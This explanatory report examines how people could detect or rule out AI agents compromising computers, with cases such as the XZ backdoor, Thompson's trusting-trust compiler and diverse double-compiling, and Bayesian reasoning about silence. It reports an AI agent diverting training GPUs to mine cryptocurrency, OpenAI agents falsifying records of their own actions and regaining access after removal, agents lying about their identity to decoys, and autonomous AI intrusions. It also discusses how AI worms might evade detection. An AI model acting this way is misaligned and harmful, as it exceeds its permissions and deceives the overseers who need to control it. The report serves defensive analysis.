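Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had no role in developing XZ or SSH. He was testing whether a change made the database slightly faster, so he wanted a computer with almost nothing else running. He noticed that SSH was using a surprising amount of processing power, even though it was only rejecting automated login attempts from the internet that used the wrong usernames. With a measuring tool, he traced the work to a part of XZ but could not identify the code responsible. He then remembered an odd error message from automated tests a few weeks earlier.

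Freund explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that he noticed the processor use first, although in the popular version of the story a half-second login delay made him suspicious. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured login times of 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 with it. The delay later gave him a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was active, because the backdoor switched itself off under some conditions.

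Freund first thought the problem was in Debian, the version of Linux he was using. The problem did not appear with XZ's public source code, because part of the malicious code was only in the packages that Jia Tan released. He became sure something was badly wrong when the same file came out with different contents during one build and was about 50 kilobytes larger than before.

Freund published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first of the two releases. By then the backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux, as well as openSUSE Tumbleweed, a version that receives new software continuously. It had not reached the stable versions that most servers run.

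The usual integrity checks would not have helped much. The releases matched their published fingerprints because Jia Tan was the publisher. Anyone who rebuilt XZ from a release package the way Linux distributions do would have rebuilt the backdoor too. Comparing the package with the public source code would have shown a difference, but release packages often contain extra files for legitimate reasons.

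#### Many observers and good luck

Because XZ was open source, Freund could trace the problem to its origin even though he was an outsider to the project, and others could quickly build on his work. Florian Weimer, another engineer, isolated the malicious code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to check whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable. If XZ had been a closed product, Freund could have reported that it was slow, but he would have had much more trouble finding out why.

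However, although anyone could have examined the releases during those five weeks, nobody else is known to have recognised the backdoor. Freund wrote on LWN, a Linux news site, that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences" (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*). For example, he had switched off a feature that briefly speeds up the processor, which made his measurements more reliable and the suspicious bursts of activity longer.

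A simple formula shows how many observers and luck can both matter. If each of n people has a chance q of noticing a backdoor in a given month, the chance that at least one of them notices is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose 100,000 people run the affected software and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing the backdoor in a given month. The chance that somebody notices it that month is then about 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that it spreads for another month.

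Luck probably affected when the XZ backdoor was discovered more than whether it would be. The backdoor was already causing crashes and error messages, so someone else might well have found it eventually. But a few months later it could have been on a vast number of servers, and the attackers could have used it to install other tools that would remain after XZ was fixed.

Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft, wondered on the podcast how many similar backdoors nobody has detected. Freund was more hopeful. He thought only about ten projects would offer this much access to so many machines, that people would now examine those projects more closely, and that programmers had caught other attempts at an earlier stage. His points are reasonable, but the attempts people caught cannot show how many they missed.

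### Evidence from outside the computer

An intruder on the suspect computer would usually have to break into other systems to alter the electricity meter, the cloud company's bill or the internet provider's traffic counts.

Financial records exposed one of the first well-known cases of computer espionage. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time. The discrepancy led him to a hacker in West Germany who was selling information to the KGB. Stoll also filled an account with invented documents about missile defence as a decoy, which kept the hacker connected long enough for the authorities to trace him.

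Outside records also exposed ROME, an experimental AI agent built by researchers linked to Alibaba. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of violations from the researchers' training servers, including traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured firewall or an outside attacker, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the times with their training records and found that the alerts came when the agent was using tools and running code. ROME had been diverting GPUs from its own training to mine cryptocurrency, which increased the researchers' costs.

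#### Electricity and heat

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can draw about 700 watts. Two of them running constantly would use around 34 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1,000 a month, which is slightly more than an average American home. Almost all of that energy turns into heat, about as much as a small electric heater produces. The owner of a small office might notice this on the bill or in the temperature of the server room. In a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, the two GPUs would account for about 0.001% of the total, too little to notice on the meter for the whole building.

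#### Cloud bills

Air and colleagues estimate that renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour. If an intruder rented them on a victim's account for 14 days, the median dwell time, the victim's bill would rise by about $1,700 to $2,700. That would alarm a small business, but a company that spends millions on cloud computing might not notice. If the intruder used a machine that the victim was already renting, the bill might not change at all, though the victim's own work would probably slow down.

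#### Traffic measured by another operator

Internet providers and other network companies keep their own counts of traffic, which an intruder on a home device cannot change. Outsiders could therefore see Kimwolf's control servers rise above Google in Cloudflare's figures. These counts work best for detecting large botnets, because a provider can easily overlook one device that sends a little extra data.

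### What traces would an AI worm leave?

A worm that carries its own model has to move a very large file and then run it. Air and colleagues list four signs defenders could look for: large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new programs for running a model, and scanning of the network for targets.

The table shows estimated transfer times for four open-weight models. The first three sizes come from *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026), and the last is the amount that Palisade's agents had to copy. The files are compressed, so they take up less than two bytes per parameter. The estimates assume that the worm can use the connection's full bandwidth.

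| Model | Size | Home upload, 20 megabits per second | Office network, 1 gigabit per second | Data centre, 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 7.0 GB | 47 minutes | 1 minute | 6 seconds |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.9 GB | 1 hour 46 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 GB | 7 hours | 8 minutes | 51 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 13 hours | 16 minutes | 1 minute 35 seconds |

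Even the smallest of these, at about 7 gigabytes, is roughly 17 million times the size of Slammer, which fitted in a single 404-byte packet. But a download of that size is ordinary in a home where people stream films or play games. An upload of that size from a TV box would be much more unusual, though it would be noticed only if someone were checking.

Running the model leaves traces for longer than copying it does. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and its smaller version to run on systems with 16, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) measured the larger model using about 80 gigabytes and producing 128 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. Guan and colleagues found that their worm, which used a model of similar memory needs, consulted it hundreds of times for each target. If a worm made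 300 requests and received 1,000 tokens each time, the work would take:

300 × 1,000 / 128 ≈ 2,340 seconds

That is about 39 minutes of steady GPU activity per target, not counting the time the model needs to process its instructions. Memory use might be even more noticeable, because the owner's programs could fail to start if the GPU's memory was already full.

These traces are of limited help. Companies with powerful GPUs often move and run large models, so a worm's activity could look like ordinary work. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, as many legitimate users do, instead of copying it from the previous machine. Running a model on a household device would be very unusual, but hardly anyone monitors those devices.

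#### A worm that uses a model elsewhere

A worm can be much smaller if it sends its requests to a model on another machine. If it makes the same 300 requests per target and each exchange contains 40 kilobytes of text, it transfers 12 megabytes per target, about 1/600 the size of the smallest model in the table and 1/10,000 the size of the largest. The victim's machine needs no GPU and uses little extra electricity.

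However, the attacker leaves traces wherever the model runs. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider can trace the activity to an account, as Anthropic did with the 2025 espionage campaign. A hijacked machine running the model has a heavily loaded GPU and receives regular connections from infected devices. The Toronto worm was designed to switch to another GPU machine if one failed, so finding one would not have stopped it.

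#### The first discovery

Each new copy of a worm gives defenders another chance to discover it. Suppose the number of copies doubles every T days, and each copy has a constant, independent risk of discovery that would give it a median dwell time of M days. There is then an even chance that someone has found at least one copy by the time the number of copies reaches:

1 + 0.69 × M/T

With a doubling time of three days and the 122-day median for espionage, this comes to about 29 copies, reached after roughly two weeks. If the worm infected only household devices and M were ten years, it would be about 840 copies, reached after a month. A worm would therefore have trouble reaching millions of machines before anyone found a copy, even if each copy were very well hidden.

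Someone who finds one copy may not recognise it as part of a worm, and malware can persist even once it is known, as Sality did for years after its discovery. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that each copy's chance of being discovered is independent of the others. If every copy hides from the same security product in the same way, a thousand infected machines may be little more likely to lead to discovery than one.

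## Could a compromise be so complete that no test would reveal it?

An AI could hide a compromise from any particular test, and nobody can prove that hiding it from every test is impossible. But to do so, the AI would have to fool checks it did not know about in advance, including some on machines it had never reached.

Most ways of finding an intruder end with someone reading a log, an alert or a comparison on a screen. If AI controls the computers, it also controls the logs, the alerts and the screen, so it might have faked a clean result. Two results in computer science seem to support this argument.

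### A compiler that hides its own corruption

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, is about compilers, the programs that turn source code into runnable files. Programmers often use the existing version of a compiler to compile the next one.

Thompson's argument has three steps. First, it is possible to write a program that produces an exact copy of its own text.

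Second, a compiler can pass on information that its source code no longer contains. Thompson's example was the code number for a special character, 11. A programmer writes the number into the compiler's source code once and compiles it. After that, the source code can refer to the character by name, because the compiled compiler already contains the number and will copy it into every later version.

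Third, a compiler can pass on a backdoor in the same way. Thompson's corrupted compiler added a secret password whenever it compiled the program that checks Unix users' passwords. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it copied the whole corruption into that version. Thompson could then delete every trace from the source code of both programs, so that someone reading it would find nothing wrong, yet recompiling it with the corrupted compiler would put the backdoor back.

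Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He thought a well-hidden bug in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

Thompson tried this at Bell Labs in about 1975 by letting another group there obtain the corrupted compiler. According to Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), the compiler also rigged the tool that people would have used to inspect compiled programs. The programmer Russ Cox later asked Thompson for the code and ran it. It is only 99 lines plus a short script, as Cox explains in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023). The other group noticed something odd, because a bug made their compiler grow each time it compiled itself. They eventually broke the backdoor's ability to copy itself, apparently without ever learning what it was.

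Thompson showed that reading a program's source code and recompiling it with a suspect compiler are not enough to rule out corruption, but he did not show that corruption can be hidden from everyone. In Cox's test, the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one was 12,918, about a fifth larger. Anyone with a clean copy and an uncorrupted tool for measuring file sizes would have seen the difference. The corruption stays hidden only if it also controls every tool people use to look for it.

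### Why no virus detector is perfect

The other result is a proof by Fred Cohen, who pioneered the study of computer viruses. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he proved that no program can always correctly determine whether any given program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs.

Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector labels it harmless, it infects other programs. The detector is wrong either way, so no detector can always be right.

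Several related tasks are impossible in the same sense. One, according to Selcuk, Orhan and Batur, is detecting behaviour that appears only when something triggers it, which is how a well-designed backdoor works.

Cohen's proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. It does not imply that any actual virus is undetectable. As Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cohen himself wrote that "No infection can exist that cannot be detected", though he added that no detection mechanism can exist that a virus cannot infect. A detector can also avoid missing viruses if its users accept false alarms. For example, a company could block every program that is not on an approved list, which would stop unlisted viruses along with many harmless programs. A detector can also check whether a file matches a clean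 copy without working out what the program does.

The same kind of limit applies to whoever is hiding the corruption. Cohen also proved that no program can always tell whether two versions of a program are equivalent. Thompson's compiler had to recognise the password program to corrupt it, so a sufficiently different version would have escaped. Cohen suggested using such a version as a defence. It would be different enough if "the best AI program of the day" could not recognise it in the time the compiler takes to run.

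That defence was much stronger in 1984, before AI models could read unfamiliar code and work out its purpose. But a compiler that had to run a large model on everything it compiled would be slow and need a lot of computing power, which might reveal the compromise.

### Checking one compiler with another

For about two decades, security specialists treated Thompson's attack as impossible to defend against. Schneier summed up the field's lore as "Everyone knows that there's no defense," then described a defence that David A. Wheeler had just published. The idea came from a short online post by Henry Spencer in 1998. Wheeler (2009) worked it out in detail in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved that it works under stated assumptions and tested it on real compilers.

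The method needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler, preferably one with a different origin. In the simplest case, where the suspect was compiled from its own source code, the steps are:

1. Compile the source code with the suspect compiler. The result should be identical to the suspect. This only confirms that the examiner has the right files and settings, because a corrupted compiler can also reproduce itself.
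2. Compile the same source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler, whose file will look different from the suspect's because the two compilers translate code in different ways. But it should behave as the source code specifies.
3. Compile the source code once more, using the new compiler from step 2.
4. Compare the result of step 3 with the suspect, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and the new compiler are two translations of the same source code. They should therefore produce the same output from the same input, and the files in step 4 should match. If the suspect has a hidden backdoor that it inserts into the compilers it builds, the files should differ, because the suspect was not used in steps 2 and 3.

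Wheeler applied the method to a compiler that other researchers had deliberately corrupted, and it exposed the corruption. He also applied it to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, using Intel's compiler as the second one, and the files matched exactly.

The GCC binaries being compared did not match at first because GCC's build process had reused some files that it should have recompiled. An earlier test on a smaller compiler also failed for innocent reasons, including two unused bytes that nobody had set to a fixed value. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove sabotage.

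The test depends on the second compiler not sharing the corruption. That compiler can be untrustworthy in other ways, as long as nothing in it affects this test. If both compilers contained the same backdoor and inserted it in the same way, the files would match and the test would wrongly clear the suspect compiler. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files must also be free of the corruption.

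This assumption is easier to satisfy because the examiner can choose the second compiler after the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the choice in advance has to corrupt every plausible candidate, and each corrupted compiler must affect the test in exactly the same way. The examiner could also write a small, slow compiler for the test and keep it secret. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to protect everything and the attacker needs only one way in.

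A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the source code itself contains a backdoor, the compiler will still pass the test, and people will have to find the backdoor by reading the code.

Few people outside research seem to have used the method. Wheeler says in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that he knows of one public case, involving a small compiler called GNU Mes. Its developers compiled it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC and got identical files. Wheeler considers this only limited reassurance, because the three systems had so much in common.

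Another approach is to start from something small enough for a person to check by hand. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the developers of one version of Linux build more than 22,000 software packages starting from a 357-byte program. However, a 25-megabyte program still has to run the first steps, and nobody can check that by hand.

### Old, offline and separately made equipment

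The method of checking one compiler with an unrelated one also works for whole computers. Wheeler recommends using equipment much older than the suspect software, because the equipment's makers could hardly have designed it to deceive people about a program that did not exist yet.

This argument is especially strong when the suspected intruder is an AI. No AI system in 2005 could have taken over a computer, so a laptop made that year and kept offline ever since is not under AI control. It would be far too slow to run a modern AI model, but it could still compare two files or calculate a file's fingerprint.

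The examiner has to make sure that the old equipment really is old. Wheeler suggests using protected original discs, because someone could have altered later copies. He also suggests comparing copies kept by different people.

Getting the evidence onto the old machine is harder. A compromised computer could supply a clean copy of its software while running a different version. Wheeler proposes shutting the computer down and reading its storage directly. Even that may not be enough, because a disk drive has its own firmware, which could return false data. A careful examiner might therefore read the memory chips with separate equipment.

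Comparing machines from different makers and countries provides another check. If a computer with an American processor and one with a Chinese processor get the same result from the same files, an intruder would have had to corrupt both in compatible ways to fake that result. Old or less advanced chips may be the most useful, since one company makes most of the advanced ones.

The sceptical argument is strongest for chips. Comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, because even honest chips contain small defects. Chip designers often have no legal right to see the details of components they license. Wheeler also mentions a sabotaged processor that University of Michigan researchers demonstrated in 2016. The sabotage could be as small as one extra gate, the basic building block of a chip's circuits, and a single factory employee could have added it. Newer X-ray methods may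 eventually let people inspect a whole chip without damaging it, but for now Thompson's pessimism about the lowest levels seems mostly justified.

Still, a secret way into a chip falls far short of a worldwide deception. A chip performs simple operations on numbers, and to falsify a security report it would have to identify which of those numbers belonged to the report and what to replace them with.

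### What a worldwide deception must keep consistent

An AI might need to falsify results from only a few machines to deceive one laboratory, but to deceive the whole world it would have to make its false records agree with each other and with everything it could not change.

A million hijacked H100 chips, for example, would draw 700 megawatts at 700 watts each, about as much as a large gas-fired power station produces. The data centres' meters, the electricity company's bills, the grid operator's measurements and the gas supplier's deliveries would all reflect that power use. An AI might falsify all of these figures, but the power station would still burn the gas, and people could measure how much was left in storage. The AI could avoid drawing extra power by using chips that were already busy with their owners' work, but it would then have to explain why that work had slowed down or invent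 its results.

Each additional record makes a compromise harder to hide. If ten organisations keep separate records of the same event, someone could compare 45 pairs of them. Some records, such as last year's printouts and people's memories, are also out of the attacker's reach. In 2026 some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, but Hugging Face could still reconstruct the attack from its own log.

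Rivalry also makes a shared deception less likely. American and Chinese intelligence agencies monitor many of the same networks and would like to catch each other's mistakes. Apple would have good reason to investigate if its engineers found something strange in Microsoft's products. The agencies might not announce a discovery, since they often keep such things secret. But they would also want to protect their own countries' computers, which would make a secret of this size hard to keep for long.

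This reply has two important weaknesses. An AI that did very little would have little to hide, and inconsistencies between records go unnoticed unless someone compares them. Cox, on research!rsc, observes that almost nobody checks whether the Linux programs they install match the published source code, although anyone could.

### How much silence should count

Probability gives a way to weigh these points. Suppose AI has compromised the world's computers, and k people or organisations are in a position to notice. Each would notice with probability p, independently of the others, unless a common-cause failure blinds them all. A common-cause failure is one fault or deception that defeats many apparently independent checks at once. If its probability is c, the probability that nobody notices anything is:

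c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^k

The first term covers the case where no observer can see the signs, and the second covers the case where the observers can see them but all happen to miss them.

If 1,000 observers each have an independent 1% chance of noticing a compromise, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If there is also a 1% chance that a common cause keeps all of them from noticing, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 0.01, nearly all of it due to the common cause.

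Now suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 1% chance of global compromise. If there is no compromise, assume that silence is certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of global compromise after silence is:

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0001

That is about 1 in 10,000, so silence lowers the estimated probability of global compromise by a factor of about a hundred. The table shows how the answer depends on c and k, with p and the starting probability still at 1%.

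| Chance of shared blindness (c) | 100 observers | 1,000 observers | 1,000,000 observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 2.3 million | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1 in 270 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 270 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 230 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 990 |
| 50% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

More observers help at first, but if there is a 1% chance that they all share a blind spot, going from a thousand observers to a million makes almost no difference to the chance that all of them miss a compromise. Cutting the chance of a shared blind spot to 0.1% makes such a miss nearly ten times less likely. A thousand offices that run the same security product on the same kind of computer may therefore provide less reassurance than a few laboratories with unrelated equipment. Wheeler's method is valuable because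 its second compiler makes a shared blind spot less likely, even though it adds only one observer.

Nobody has measured c, and 1% is only an illustration. Even without an attacker, separately made systems can fail together. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different programmers wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it too. A capable AI would presumably look for such shared weaknesses, which is a reason to set c higher, while old machines, physical measurements and rival states are reasons to set it lower. A range from 0.1% to 10% seems defensible, and would put the result between 1 in 95,000 and 1 in 990.

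The other inputs are also uncertain. The result is roughly proportional to the starting probability, so someone who started at 10% would end at about 1 in 900. People also sometimes raise false alarms, so silence is not quite certain even without a compromise. A 50% chance of a convincing false alarm would make silence weaker evidence and raise the result from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

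A lack of evidence counts against a compromise only to the extent that someone has looked in a way that would probably have found it. The value of p, each observer's chance of noticing a compromise, therefore matters most when people have had little time or ability to look. If AI had taken control yesterday, p might be only 1 in 100,000. If none of 1,000 observers reported anything, the probability of global compromise would then fall only from 1% to 0.99%. The same applies to places that hardly anyone inspects, such as firmware.

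Finding no sign of compromise is therefore much better evidence against a global compromise than against a small, hidden one. If an AI controlled the firmware of a few thousand machines, that could easily escape notice, but a global compromise would have to include layers that many people watch closely.

### Claims that no result can count against

People who say that AI secretly controls the world's computers may be making very different kinds of claim. One person might predict that if investigators remove the disks from a hundred ordinary office computers and examine them with old, offline equipment, they will find altered software on many of them. If the investigators find none, that person has to become less confident. Because the prediction could fail, its success would be some evidence for the claim.

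Someone might claim that AI controls everything and makes every test come out clean. They could then treat a clean result as evidence that the AI hides well and a suspicious one as evidence that it is there, so no test could disprove the claim.

The possibility of such a compromise is no reason to believe it has happened. Evidence supports a claim only if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Tests are certain to find nothing if AI hides perfectly, but they are also certain, or nearly certain, to find nothing if there is no AI to find. The probability therefore stays at 1 in 100 however many people look, as the bottom row of the table shows. Finding nothing would be equally consistent with a human conspiracy that was just as well hidden, or with a benevolent AI that secretly protected every computer.

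It is also a mistake to count both discovery and silence in a claim's favour. The probability someone gives a claim before a test has to equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone gives global compromise a 1% chance. They think a test has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, and an alarm would increase their estimate to 20%. For the average to come out at 1%, silence must reduce their estimate to about 0.6%:

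(0.01 − 0.02 × 0.20) / 0.98 ≈ 0.006

So anyone who would treat an alarm as confirmation has to treat silence as evidence against the claim, even if only slightly.

People often move from a claim they can test to one they can't without noticing. They begin by expecting the security software to find something. When it doesn't, they decide that the AI controls the software, and when an old laptop also tests clean, they decide that the AI must have tampered with the disk. Either explanation could be true, and Thompson's compiler shows that the first is reasonable to check. But each one adds another condition that has to hold, and adding conditions can't make a claim more probable.

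In the calculation with 1,000 observers, a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromise remains if none of them reports one. More than 99% of that chance comes from the case in which no observer could detect a compromise. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce the chance, but a test with unrelated equipment might.

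## What evidence would distinguish AI control from a human attack or a fault?

To establish AI control, investigators need evidence that AI agents are making the decisions and that the system's owners have tried and failed to remove them. Most supposed signs of an AI takeover, such as outages and strange messages, show neither. A bad update, a human intruder or a person using AI can crash a server, so the damage alone seldom reveals the cause. Investigators learn more from records of who gave the instructions and from what happens when someone tries to stop the activity.

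The table applies this to the five claims. The "innocent explanation" is the most likely way the evidence could appear if the claim were false, though it may still involve a crime.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Best innocent explanation | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems have flaws that AI could exploit | An AI model reports an unknown flaw, and the software's maker reproduces it | Testers cannot reproduce most of the reported flaws | False alarms, or flaws that no attacker could reach | Software makers, independent testers |
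| AI-assisted attack | A person's instructions to a model match commands in the victim's logs | Full records of the attack show no use of AI | Ordinary scripts, or a skilled human | The victim, the AI provider, police |
| Unauthorised AI intrusion | An agent's records show it leaving its assigned task, and the victim's logs agree | Someone told the agent to attack that victim | A person used the agent's account | The company running the agent, the victim, outside investigators |
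| Agents spread and survive removal | Copies on hijacked machines make new decisions after their operators lose access | Everything stops when one account or server closes | Ordinary malware that restarts itself, or an accomplice | Hosting companies, internet providers, police in several countries |
| AI controls infrastructure | Agents keep running equipment while engineers on site try to lock them out | Engineers regain control by switching to manual operation | A faulty controller, or a mistake that locked the staff out | Plant engineers, equipment makers, safety regulators |

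If investigators find messages in which a person chose the victims, they have good evidence of an AI-assisted attack, but also a reason to doubt that the AI agents acted on their own. No single incident could establish that AI had compromised the world's computers.

### Why common suspicions are weak evidence

#### A large outage

Several large American organisations had system failures within a week in November 2026. Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) reports that Microsoft's email service went down for nearly a day, a router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, and the National Security Agency's classified network failed. IBTimes UK's *Is Microsoft Outlook Outage a Cyberattack?* (2026) described online speculation about an attack on the first day.

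Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that officials had looked closely at the outages and ruled out cyberattacks. He blamed the outages on companies fixing flaws on a much larger scale than before. If he is right, AI contributed indirectly, by finding so many flaws that companies had to rush out the fixes. But this explanation only partly fits the Microsoft case, because one of the two bugs responsible had gone unnoticed for three months. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also lists a recent update and an unrelated shortage of server capacity as contributing causes.

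During the outage, a Microsoft executive wrote that there was no indication of malicious activity, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft services outage* (2026). Such an early statement is weak evidence, because engineers who don't yet know the cause can't rule much out. The later explanation is stronger evidence because it identifies particular faults and explains how the failure spread from one group of servers to the next.

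Attacks cause a minority of outages. Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, cites a report by the software company Splunk that attributes about 30% of downtime at large companies to cybersecurity problems. The rest came mostly from network, application and infrastructure failures. Haranas found that bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems were the main causes of the year's major cloud outages, although drone strikes caused one.

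Even experts can mistake a fault for an attack. When the network company Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025, its engineers first suspected a huge flood of hostile traffic. According to Computer Weekly, they suspected this because service kept briefly recovering and Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate systems, had gone down at the same time. The status page's failure was a coincidence, and a file too large for the software that read it had caused the outage. Measurements by the monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) provided a useful outside check, showing errors inside Cloudflare's servers but no general trouble reaching them.

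An outage would be strong evidence of AI control if investigators recovered an AI agent's record of the command that caused it and the owners then repeatedly failed to shut the agent out.

#### Strange device behaviour

A phone may get hot because it is installing an update, and a thermostat may seem to change by itself because someone else in the house has the password. Rare events also happen often across billions of devices. If one in a million of the 21.1 billion connected devices did something its owner couldn't explain today, there would be about 21,000 such incidents.

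The evidence would be much stronger if a laboratory copied the device's storage and found a hidden program that sent requests to an AI model and followed the instructions it received. Finding the same program on devices that had seemed normal would strengthen the evidence further, because it would show that the investigators had not just collected reports of strange behavior.

#### Fast or fluent attacks

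Speed and fluent writing are both poor evidence of AI control. The Slammer worm spread around the world in minutes without AI, and many human criminals write well.

Fast adaptation is a more telling sign. An ordinary script can try a thousand passwords in a minute, but it cannot read an unfamiliar error message, work out what went wrong and write a suitable new program. If logs record an intruder doing this every few seconds on several networks at once, a human team is an unlikely explanation, though a person may still have chosen the targets. Even with the AI company's own records, experts disagreed about how much of the 2025 espionage campaign to credit to Claude. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial but that he found the extent to which the AI had organised them worrying.

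#### An AI model's statement that it has taken over

A model's claim that it has taken control of computers is weak evidence, and so is its denial. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot of fiction about machines seizing power, and a user can easily get one to play that part. Models also report successes they haven't had, as Claude did when it gave the spies passwords that didn't work.

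Such a statement would deserve attention if it correctly described, in advance, specific actions on systems the model had no permission to use. Investigators would then need the model's own records, because a person could have carried out the actions and written the statement.

### Identifying the model behind an attack

Attribution usually means working out which person, group or government carried out an attack. When the attacker is an AI agent, investigators also want to know which model it uses, and the victim's records may be enough to find out. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offered an intruder something valuable, such as login keys, in return for naming its model or writing ordinary office text, such as a risk assessment. Software then compared the text with samples from known models, whose writing differs in wording and organisation.

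On two decoys, the combined method picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. Most of that success came from agents that answered honestly. The writing alone identified the model in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In 92% of runs, another decoy identified which of four programs was running the model.

The researchers also told agents to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of those runs. Accuracy based on the stated name fell from 95% to 8%, but the software still identified the right model from its writing 77% of the time. The test was easier than a real investigation because it involved only six models and one task, and the software already had samples from all six on the same decoy.

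Every attacker in the study was an AI agent, so the results do not show how often the method would mistake a human for one. The method also cannot show who controls an attack, because a criminal and a runaway agent could use the same model. An attacker might also leave misleading clues on purpose. Conscia, which sells security services, warns that agents could imitate another group's habits consistently and at scale. It gives no real case, but the agents' willingness to lie about their names makes the idea plausible.

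### What stronger evidence would look like

#### Recovered model files and agent records

Investigators have recovered agents' records from several attacks, sometimes because the attackers were careless. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the DeepSeek model through an agent program called Hermes. The agent accidentally exposed the hacker's working files, including its own session logs, on the open internet.

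The logs showed which actions were the agent's and which were the hacker's. The agent had searched for targets and tried to break in by itself, but none of the attempts that Unit 42 described as autonomous succeeded. The hacker achieved the confirmed successes manually, including stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. Without the logs, an observer could easily have attributed the whole campaign to the AI. By November, Unit 42 was reporting that other attackers had used an agent framework called Cairn to break into semiconductor, defence and civic organisations autonomously.

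Records can also show that a person was directing the AI. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, the security firm Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts that had led an AI to run 5,317 commands, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. That is about one human message for every five commands, which is clear evidence of an AI-assisted human attack.

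Records from the attacker's side are more convincing when the victim's records match them. The Record reports that the security firm Hunt.io found stolen credentials and AI agent logs on the attackers' server while an intrusion into Thailand's finance ministry was still under way. But the ministry had not publicly confirmed a breach, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Thailand*.

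#### Decisions adapted to each target, with no human instructions

In one session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent gave up on a product after finding few installations it could attack. It then compared ten other product families, picked a more promising one, and checked a sample of the 25,209 installations it found in China. Unit 42 could not recover any human input after the first task.

That is good evidence that the agent chose its own next steps, but weaker evidence that nobody was supervising it. The hacker gave orders through the messaging app Telegram, so some messages may never have reached the exposed server. To rule out further instructions, investigators would need to search the messaging accounts, the AI provider's records and the suspects' own devices. Even if they found none, a person set the original task, so this was an AI-assisted attack.

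#### Activity after the operators are cut off

If an intrusion continues after police arrest the suspected operators and the AI provider closes their accounts, an AI might be running it without them, or they might have an accomplice. It might also be ordinary malware, which can keep spreading for years after its author abandons it.

Decisions that respond to new events would help to rule out ordinary malware. If the intruder exploits a flaw that became public a week after the arrests, or writes a sensible reply to an email that arrived yesterday, a program with a fixed plan cannot be responsible. An accomplice still could be, so investigators should look for the model making the decisions and anyone sending it messages.

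#### Coordinated resistance to removal

Malware often reinstalls itself after deletion, and the agents at OpenAI regained access by using material that earlier agents had left behind, but neither requires a plan to resist removal. A response at one site to something that had happened only at another would be evidence of coordination, such as agents in Brazil changing their passwords minutes after engineers in Norway deleted a copy.

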